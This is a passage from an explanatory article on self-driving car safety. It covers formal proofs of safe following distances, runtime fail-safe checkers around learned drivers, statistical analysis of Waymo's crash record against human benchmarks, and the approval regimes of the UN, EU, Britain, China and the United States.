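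The proof doesn't cover tyre friction or sideways movement, which is harder because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping. It also requires the rear car's guaranteed braking to be weaker than the front car's hardest braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on the same condition, yet they suggest setting a higher guaranteed braking rate for automated cars. A car set to 9 m/s² behind one assumed to brake at up to 8 m/s² would fall outside the proof, and could have the mid-braking collision that Koopman and colleagues described.

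Computer checking covers only the model file, so the article describing it can still contain errors. In Strauss and Mitsch's paper, one term of the printed distance formula is missing a factor of the response time squared. With a response time of two seconds and acceleration of 3 m/s², this makes the gap 4.5 metres too short. It is presumably a misprint, since neither theorem would hold with it, but an engineer who copied the formula would build an unsafe car.

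### A challenge to automatic verifiers

KeYmaera X needs a person to supply the main ideas of a proof, such as the invariant. Fully automatic tools would be more convenient, but in 2018 they could not handle RSS. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) presents five problems about cars on a straight road and lists nine such tools, none of which could express the problems.

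The problems are hard because the cars move continuously while their software makes decisions in discrete steps, the number of cars is not fixed, and the required response depends on what was safe earlier. Some problems are about whether the rules prevent crashes. Others are about whether a car can obey the rules at all, since rules that no car could follow would trivially count as safe.

Stating the original rules precisely also exposed flaws in them. The rules include a response time for the car's reaction to danger, but they assume that the car observes everyone's position and speed without delay. Roohi and colleagues argue that cars following the rules can crash when observations are delayed. The natural fix is to include the age of the sensor data in the response time, though they warn that any fix needs its own proof.

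They also read the original as forbidding a rear car that has stopped in a dangerous situation from ever moving forward again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say in a passing remark that the restriction ends when the distance becomes safe, but a programmer working only from the formal definition could miss this.

Proofs have since become easier. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that 27 of the 32 statements its case studies needed were provable automatically or with trivial help, and that an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes a proof about an aircraft collision-avoidance system that shrank from over 200 steps to 16. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents an algorithm that finds which assumptions a safety proof for intersections needs. The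 main difficulty now is probably choosing a realistic model.

### Traffic rules in logic

Researchers also translate traffic rules into logic. Most use *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, but Harper and colleagues wrote their overtaking checks as database queries.

Take the rule about stopped school buses. In words, whenever a bus is showing its stop signals and the car still has room to stop, the car must not pass until the signals go off. In symbols:

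G((signals ∧ room) → (¬pass W ¬signals))

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", → means "if so, then" and ¬ means "not". W means "until", but also covers the case where the bus's signals never turn off. The condition about room matters because a car already beside the bus when the lights come on cannot obey the rule.

A small change of wording can create a loophole in such a rule. "If the car has stopped for a bus, it must stay stopped until the signals go off" sounds similar, but a car that never stops would satisfy it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) rewrites RSS in a logic of obligations to expose such ambiguities, which are easy to miss in ordinary language.

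The formula also needs a definition of each term. The software needs a precise model of the lanes to decide whether a car is passing, and it needs to recognise the stop arm to evaluate "signals". In Austin, the remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that the bus had no active signals, and a checker that accepted this answer would have let the car go.

### Ranking the rules

Rules sometimes conflict, and one solution is to rank them. The software compares two plans on the most important rule first and moves down the list only if they tie. In 2019, researchers at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed a more flexible version called *rulebooks*, in which some rules can be ranked equally or left unranked relative to each other.

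Suppose avoiding collisions ranks first, staying on the right side of a solid line second and keeping traffic moving third.

| Situation | Plan | Collision | Crosses line | Delays traffic | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs out | Brake in lane | Yes | No | No | |
| | Steer into an empty lane | No | Yes | No | Chosen |
| A van blocks the lane | Wait | No | No | Yes | Chosen |
| | Pass on a clear road | No | Yes | No | |

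The ranking works well for the child but keeps the car behind the van for as long as the van stays there. Swapping the last two rules would let the car cross a solid line to save one second. A better list might put "do not block traffic for more than two minutes" above the line rule and "avoid shorter delays" below it. The collision rule also needs a threshold, because any moving car has a tiny risk of crashing and a strict ranking would keep it parked. People still have to choose the order and the thresholds, but a ranking makes those choices visible.

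### Checking each path before driving it

Engineers can rarely prove in advance that a complicated planner always behaves well. They can instead have a simpler program check each path while the car is driving.

The checker first calculates everywhere other road users could be, within the assumed limits. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 metres per second and can speed up or brake at 2 m/s². After one second the cyclist will have travelled 4 to 6 metres, after two seconds 6 to 14 metres, and after three seconds roughly 6 to 24 metres. These *reachable sets* grow so fast that a car would hardly move if its whole planned route had to avoid them.

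The car therefore prepares an intended path and a *fail-safe path*, which usually ends in a stop (*Better Safe Than Sorry*, 2024). Only the fail-safe path has to stay clear of every place that other road users could reach. The car can then follow the intended path for a fraction of a second, provided that it could still stop safely afterwards.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses the same induction as RSS. The car always starts with a verified fail-safe path, and it accepts a new path only if the new path also leaves it a verified fail-safe path. If the check fails, the planner adjusts the path and tries again. If no version passes, the car follows the fail-safe path from the previous step.

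A gentle fail-safe path is more comfortable but makes the car drive more cautiously, because the checker has to allow for everything other road users could do before the car stops. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds at 8 m/s² and 6.9 seconds at 2 m/s². The 2018 study used a compromise of 4 m/s², at which stopping takes 3.5 seconds.

Christian Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested a checker of this kind in 2020, using critical situations recorded in city traffic. They assumed that other road users might do anything that traffic rules allow. The car drove only safe paths, even when its planner ignored everyone else on the road, which is strong evidence that the checker did not depend on a good planner. The other road users were recordings, so the tests could not show whether the car's stops would surprise a driver behind it.

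### Checkers around learned drivers

The same arrangement suits an *end-to-end* driver, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands, because the checker needs only the network's output. A complex controller drives, and a simple one takes over when the complex one's choices are unsafe.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies such a checker to a language model's driving decisions. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to check traffic rules, and all their possible movements to check safety. It also keeps ready a fail-safe path that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

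Companies have described similar designs. In December 2025, Waymo described a separate onboard layer that checks the paths its learned model generates. In January 2026, Nvidia described a driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which a learned model runs beside a conventional driving system, and an evaluator determines when to fall back on the conventional one. These descriptions are not proofs, and to judge the designs, an outsider would need to know what assumptions each checker relies on, which situations it covers and how often it intervenes.

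*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) compares three ways of applying a proof to a neural network. Suppose the network gives accelerating a score of 60%, holding speed 30% and braking 10%, and only accelerating is unsafe. A *monitor* rejects the network's first choice and applies a fallback, such as braking. A *shield* picks the highest-scoring safe action, so the car holds its speed. The third way is to search the network for every situation in which it would choose an unsafe action. If there are none, the car needs no monitor for the hazards that the proof covers.

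They tried the search on networks trained to drive in a single lane behind other cars. For the first network, the search took 3.6 hours and found 538 crashes in the simulator's default traffic. Braking would have prevented at least one of them. The search found 4,852 crashes for an improved network. Training alone had therefore not made either network safe. These counts come from a deliberate search for failures and aren't crash rates, so they don't show that the second network would crash more often in ordinary driving.

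Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator didn't match its written specification. In the default setting, the "brake" command lowered a target speed in steps of 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up towards 15. A proof based on the specification would have been valid, but it would not have applied to how the simulated car behaved. They trained new networks with a command that actually braked.

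### What still needs testing

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof depends on the accuracy of the car's perception and its assumptions about other road users. Small measurement errors are easy to handle by leaving a larger gap. If the vehicle ahead may be a metre closer and half a metre per second slower than measured, the 42-metre gap at 108 km/h has to grow to about 45 metres. But a larger gap does not help if the car fails to detect the vehicle at all. A checker that shares the planner's perception will approve a path through the undetected vehicle, so the checker should have its own sensors and detection software where possible.

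Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that proof greatly reduces the amount of testing. They estimate that showing a rate of one death per billion hours by driving alone would take about thirty billion miles, repeated after every change to the planner. New perception software is easier to test, because engineers can replay old recordings. They expect to need only about 100,000 hours of recordings by combining several sensing systems.

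The reply is right about planning but too optimistic about perception. The saving depends on the sensing systems rarely failing together, and heavy rain or a dirty windscreen can affect several at once. The way a car drives also changes what its sensors pick up. If a new planner passes closer to parked vans, old recordings made further from the vans will make children hidden behind them look easier to detect than they are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest altering the recordings to compensate, which again raises the question of whether the altered images are realistic.

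A company can use each assumption in a proof as a safety performance indicator by tracking how often it fails, such as how often vehicles ahead brake harder than 8 m/s². If hard braking turns out to be ten times as common as the company assumed, engineers can lengthen the car's following distance.

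## What crash records show

Once cars carry passengers, their crash record is a combined test of the sensors, the planning and the assumptions behind them. It is also the easiest evidence for people to understand. But deaths and serious injuries are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record gives a reliable rate for them.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true rate were F deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be about e^(−F·n). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, the fleet has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

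e^(−F·n) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/F ≈ 3/F

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

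All those miles would show only that the cars are no worse than average. Proving a modest improvement takes far more. If H is the human rate and λ (lambda) is the car's, the distance is:

n = λ·((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²

The first number sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car about 99. Chance typically moves a count of 99 by about 10 either way, so the difference of 25 is barely large enough to trust. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, proving a smaller improvement takes many more miles. A car that is 5% safer would need 215 billion.

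Less severe crashes give answers sooner because there are more of them.

| Measure | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles to show the car is no worse, if none occur | Miles to show it is 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Counting minor crashes gives a quicker answer, but they are an imperfect guide to deaths. A car could be excellent at avoiding minor crashes in slow traffic and still make a rare mistake at high speed that kills someone.

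Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive enough miles before launch to prove their cars were safe. That is still true for deaths. But a large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one, and one company has now driven enough to show a large reduction in injuries.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 55 fewer serious crashes than a human benchmark, a reduction of 94.8%. The benchmark must therefore be 58 crashes (55 ÷ 0.948), which means Waymo's cars had three.

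| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

With so few serious crashes, the count could easily have been one or six by chance instead of three. An exact Poisson interval, the standard method for counts of rare events, gives the range of true averages consistent with the observed count. A fleet with a true average of 8.8 would have three or fewer serious crashes only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true average of 0.62 would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. Compared with 58, these limits give a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

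The data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, but they aren't enough to tell whether the improvement is sevenfold or fiftyfold. There is also too little data to judge each city separately. In Atlanta, for example, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the same distance. Waymo had none, but a fleet no better than human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time.

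Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% in its analysis of about 170 million miles to 94% at the end of March 2026 and 95% in June. The rise from March to June is weak evidence that the driving improved. Waymo (2026) had reported 47 fewer serious crashes in March, which implies that three occurred, the same number as in June. The percentage rose because those three crashes were compared with more miles. The count for the newest quarter may also increase later, because Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious and lists the crash as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication.

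### Which crashes become rarer

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version of this comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They sorted crashes from 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types and compared each with police-reported crashes on similar streets in the same places. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, the largest difference of any type. Its injury crash rate was 92% lower for crashes involving pedestrians, 82% lower for those involving cyclists and 82% lower for those involving motorcycles.

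Waymo's data to June 2026, with nearly five times the mileage, have much the same pattern.

| Injury crashes by type | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
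| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's 96% reduction in intersection crashes is remarkable because the count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. If one driver causes each two-car crash, a car that made no mistakes but never avoided anyone else's would be in about half as many crashes. Waymo's cars must therefore also avoid most of the crashes that other drivers would cause, or the benchmark must overstate the danger on their routes. Both may be partly true.

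Rear-end crashes fell by 48%, about what one would expect from a car that hardly ever hits the vehicle ahead but still gets hit from behind. Critics have suggested that robotaxis cause such crashes by braking abruptly. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that people hit Waymo's cars more.

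### What insurers paid for

Police records describe crashes, but liability insurance claims roughly indicate who was responsible, because people claim against the driver they blame. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party claims. The human baseline came from Swiss Re's records of insured drivers, matched by postcode to the places where Waymo operates.

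Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have had, and no injury claims. The second study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims (nine instead of 78) and 92% fewer injury claims (two instead of 26). Because there were only two injury claims, the estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anything from 72% to 99%.

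The second study also accounted for vehicle age. Waymo's cars are fairly new, and new cars have better brakes and often emergency braking, so comparing Waymo's cars with all cars on the road might attribute to the software a benefit that came from the hardware. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

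Claims are also an imperfect measure, because some are filed years after a crash and some injured people never file one. Waymo employees co-wrote the studies, so this second kind of evidence comes from much the same people as the first.

### Building the human benchmark

Every percentage so far depends on an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed. To make that estimate, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage for the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeway driving. It then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, since people crash more often per mile on dense downtown streets than in the suburbs.

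Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for crashes that are not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, whereas Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury, so the company divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's estimated reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably understates its reductions slightly.

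A robotaxi company counts its own cars' crashes over its own cars' miles, so its rate should be compared with the national rate of *crashed vehicles* per mile, rather than crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, and 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first number makes its crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

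Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. This avoids arguments about blame, and the comparison with human drivers is fair because their crashes are counted the same way.

In San Francisco, the choice of area can greatly change the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27, using the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets where its cars work. Neither is plainly wrong, though Waymo's comes closer to estimating what would happen if people drove those same trips. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate for the wider area, and the company now reports a rate 90% lower than its own benchmark.

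The benchmark's year also matters, because human driving changes. Waymo's September 2025 release notes (Waymo, 2025) include a benchmark file whose name refers to 2022, when American roads were deadlier than they are now. This difference is worth correcting for, but it could not explain the results. Even if Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes were three times too high, human drivers would have had 19 such crashes, compared with Waymo's three.

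### An independent count

Critics can object that Waymo analysed its own safety record. The company replies that anyone can check the analysis, because it publishes its miles by location, the federal report number of each crash and the data behind the benchmark. Its papers have also passed peer review. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan whom Waymo quotes, thinks the results' consistency across cities counts in their favour.

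The IIHS study is better evidence than any of this because its researchers decided for themselves what to count. Starting with the reports companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, they removed duplicates and incidents that happened on private property, involved a human driving, or were too minor to be crashes. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

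Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

This filtering is needed because the human rate counts only crashes reported to police, while the Waymo data include crashes of every size. Without it, the sample's 372 driverless Waymo crashes give a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than human drivers' police-reported rate. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports, the impact changes each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

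The judgements still depend on descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify similar reports and found a bias that apparently came from the companies' wording. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Human readers are probably harder to mislead, but the same bias could affect the IIHS finding that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10 of the 64 crashes. The bias matters less for the overall crash rate, which does not depend on who hit whom.

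The IIHS researchers also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage figures. Waymo would have to have overstated its miles about threefold to account for all of a 68% reduction.

### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets because, the company says, it has too few freeway miles to analyse. The results therefore don't show how safe the cars are on freeways, where a mistake at 65 mph is far more likely to kill than one in town and skill at intersections doesn't help. They also don't show how safely the cars drive in snow, because the five areas get hardly any.

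About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang examined the more severe driverless crashes and found that someone was injured in 44% of crashes when the automated car was occupied, 14% when it was empty, and 28% overall. If all of Waymo's cars had been occupied and injuries had risen in proportion, from 28% to 44%, its 183 injury crashes would have been about 285, still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

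The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo accepts that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable but says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If the worst drivers cover a tenth of the miles and cause half of the harm, as in the earlier example, the remaining drivers would have had about 32 serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo's three crashes would be 91% fewer than that.

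Crash counts miss some harms. If a car swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash does not appear in Waymo's comparison unless something touched the robotaxi, though police records also omit untouched vehicles. Illegally passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance is not a crash, so these failures have to be counted separately.

Finally, robotaxis could add traffic. At current rates, Waymo's cars can drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increase. Waymo's argument that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall rests on a wrong calculation. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey still adds a little risk, however good the car is.

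### Deaths

No one died in a reported crash involving a driverless car in the United States from 2021 to 2024. This is weak evidence of safety. At the human crash rates in the IIHS study, human drivers covering Waymo's 50 million miles would be expected to be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes, with about a one-in-three chance of none.

People have since died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at traffic lights, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. It is hard to see what the Waymo could have done. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist. Both crashes are presumably among the company's three serious ones, two of which were in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area.

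Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths because it considers its mileage too low, and the arithmetic supports this. The IIHS human rate is about 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles, which is about twice the usual death rate because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles should produce six. If Waymo has had two, the true average for that distance could be anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2, so its cars might be no better than human drivers at avoiding fatal crashes, though the other results make that seem unlikely. Three fatal crashes in 410 million miles, where human drivers would have had nine, would be enough to show that the cars are better. At more than four million miles a week, the fleet should reach that total early in 2027.

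### Tesla, Zoox, Baidu and the lorries

Crash rates for other American operators usually can't be calculated because their mileage is missing. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. The study attributed 10 police-reportable crashes to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, none of them coded as driverless. That count alone doesn't show how safely Zoox's cars drive, since 10 crashes over 50 million miles would be a far better record than 10 over one million.

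Tesla's crash records are harder to interpret because its customers mostly supervise the software while it drives. A crash rate for supervised driving measures the software and the driver together, so even a large number of supervised miles can't show how safe the software would be with nobody at the wheel. If drivers prevent nine out of ten of the crashes the software would otherwise have, the software alone would crash ten times as often as the published rate.

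Baidu runs its robotaxis mainly in China, outside the American crash reporting system. Total trips or kilometres show how large the service is, but to show that it is safe, researchers would need a full list of its crashes and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets, with a crash defined the same way for both.

Driverless lorries spend most of their time on motorways, so their crash rate should be compared with that of human-driven heavy vehicles there. Their fleets are also new and have few miles of data. By the rule of three, a million miles without a crash shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below three per million miles, which is just under the national average for all vehicles on all roads. Motorways usually have fewer crashes per mile than that average, so a driverless lorry could beat it and still crash more often than the drivers it replaces.

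Without the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, Jang studied the mix of crash types instead. Among driverless crashes, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share, and the share involving a single vehicle was between 0.19 and 0.56 times. This fits Waymo's findings, which is unsurprising because Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes. The method also cannot identify an operator with a high crash rate, because a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

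Companies also code crashes differently. Waymo records the operator of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise recorded a remote operator, so a researcher who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is just as misleading as a sign of how severe a crash was. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, mostly because companies tow cars that can no longer drive themselves, even after a minor collision.

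### Another company, another city, another release

Waymo's record does not show that self-driving cars in general are safe, though it is sometimes cited as if it did. The best counterexample is Cruise. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco. The IIHS study later counted 41 police-reportable crashes in Cruise's driverless operation. At Waymo's crash rate, that many crashes would correspond to 32 million driverless miles, far more than Cruise ever claimed.

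A new city is a smaller change than a new company, but the first results are hard to interpret because they include few crashes. In Austin, the IIHS study found Waymo's crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. After 21 million miles there, Waymo's injury crashes were 84% below its benchmark.

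Insurers use *credibility weighting* to estimate risk when a customer does something new. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to driverless cars. The method combines the old record with the limited data from the new place, and gives the local data more weight as they accumulate. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate was about 1.25 crashes per million miles outside Austin and 3.6 in Austin. Giving Austin a weight of 20% produces an estimate of 1.7, which was a much better guess than 3.6. The weight depends on a judgement of how similar the places are. For a first winter in a snowy city, the old record should count for much less.

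Software is the hardest case because it changes constantly. Waymo pools its miles across releases, arguing that smaller groups would contain too few crashes to analyse. The pooled figure is a fair summary of the past, but it can hide a bad release. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars have about 2.7 injury crashes weekly. If an update doubled that rate, the company would need roughly a month to be reasonably sure that the increase was not chance. At the same mileage, the cars have about two serious crashes a year. If a release doubled that rate, detecting the increase could take years, and the company would have replaced the release many times by then.

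## Approval before deployment and oversight after it

Crash statistics come too late to inform the decision to put a new autonomous car on the road. That decision has to rest on evidence available before launch, and someone must be able to stop the cars if the decision proves wrong. A government authority makes the decision in Europe and Japan, while in the United States the manufacturer mostly makes it, though some states also require a permit.

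### Through the UN rules step by step

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum in Geneva adopted its first rules for cars, buses and lorries with automated driving systems. Suppose a company applies for approval of a robotaxi it has built for city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h.

The authority assesses the company as well as the car. It audits the company's *safety management system*, its procedures for finding hazards, deciding whether to release software and handling reports from the road. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, this system must cover the driving system's full life cycle, so the company must maintain it after launch. A good auditor would pick one near miss from the test fleet and ask who heard about it, what they decided and whether the fix worked.

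The company also submits a safety case, an argument that the car drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. The authority reviews this argument. It also audits whether the company's scenarios cover the conditions the company could reasonably foresee (Inside Global Tech, 2026). For example, a reviewer might notice that the robotaxi will share streets with trams but no scenario includes a tram.

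Much of the evidence will come from simulators, so the company must show that its test tools are credible. Track and road tests then check whether the car behaves as described in the safety case. These tests can expose a false claim, but there are too few of them to measure a crash rate.

Once the robotaxi is in service, the company must monitor its performance and report significant safety events. The car must also carry a recorder so investigators can find out what the system was doing before a crash. This oversight matters most for rare faults, because the fleet will soon encounter more situations than it did in all the tests.

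### One set of requirements, two treaties

The forum adopted the requirements in two forms because its members approve cars in different ways. *UN Regulation No. 185* belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. If the Dutch authority approves the robotaxi under it, other countries applying the regulation recognise that approval, so the company doesn't have to repeat the process in each one.

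*Global Technical Regulation No. 26* falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to write the requirements into its own law, and the regulation creates no international approval. The session record on GlobalAutoRegs lists 12 votes in favour, including those of China, the EU and the United States, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining. A country that votes in favour must start its own rule-making process but does not have to adopt a binding rule.

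Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations notified member countries on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends, which should be at the end of January 2027. News reports in June put this about a month away, which was too early. A country can stay out by objecting, or by giving notice that it won't apply the regulation from the date it enters into force.

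Mutual recognition saves repeated work, but it makes every country depend on the authority that granted the approval. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities also applied to countries that merely receive an approved vehicle. According to UNECE, Britain replied that they applied only to the granting authority. A manufacturer can choose where to apply, so it has a reason to seek a lenient authority. The receiving countries should at least see the reasons for each approval and the later incident reports.

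### The argument over pass marks

The rules set few numerical limits, so two authorities could disagree about the same safety case, with no figure in the text to settle it. One might accept a car that detects 99% of cyclists in time, while the other might insist on 99.9%, which allows a tenth as many late detections.

The industry associations OICA and CLEPA reply that a safety-case approach gives high levels of safety while leaving room for innovation. Their argument is reasonable, because a fixed test covers only what its designers thought of, and manufacturers can tune a car to pass it. A 50 km/h shuttle and a motorway lorry also need different limits. Regulators can still require minimum tests alongside the safety case, as the EU already does in its cut-in and pedestrian rules. China told the UN working party in January that its national regulation would build on the UN draft with more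 detailed provisions.

A drafting problem makes the lack of limits worse. In September, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An authority could therefore follow the whole assessment section and never check a requirement that the manufacturer has to meet.

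The drafting group has another three years to work on the rules, and a separate workshop on applying them first met on 15 October. If authorities used the workshop to compare how they judged the same anonymised safety case, they would soon learn how much their judgments differ.

### Europe, Britain and China

The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under its 2022 regulation, whose driving requirements are described in earlier sections. A manufacturer applies to one member state's authority, and the approval holds across the EU. The regulation originally covered only small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. According to Inside Global Tech, the EU will probably bring the UN regulation into this system soon after its adoption. Approval doesn't determine where a vehicle may run, because member states still control traffic law and local transport services.

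Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, and a named company becomes responsible for how it drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also look after the trip, for example by dealing with breakdowns. A person who could take over is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, which matters because the system relies on the manufacturer's own evidence. The government was still consulting on the Act's safety principles in June 2026 and has aimed to put the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

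China is moving from pilots to a mandatory national standard. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars, one for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one for specified roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Because these permissions are narrow, a mistaken approval would do less harm, and the ministry knows exactly which roads to watch.

| System | Who decides before launch | What happens elsewhere |
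|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | One country's approval authority | Other countries applying it recognise the approval |
| EU | One member state's approval authority | The approval holds across the EU |
| Britain | The government, plus an operator licence if nobody on board is in charge | The authorisation covers Great Britain |
| China | The industry ministry | Pilot permissions name particular roads |
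| United States | The manufacturer, plus a permit in some states | Each state sets its own conditions |

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. These cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and none yet specifies how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA, the federal regulator, doesn't approve a car before it goes on the road, but it can investigate the car afterward and require a recall if it finds a safety defect.

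Letting manufacturers certify their own cars becomes awkward when a car has no place for a driver. In 2022 Zoox certified a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA questioned whether the vehicle could meet standards written for cars with drivers. In August 2025 the agency closed its inquiry and granted an exemption for demonstrations. Zoox needed a separate exemption to run a paid service, and that kind allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla also designed its Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals. If a company certifies such a car as compliant, NHTSA has to look for violations after production has started.

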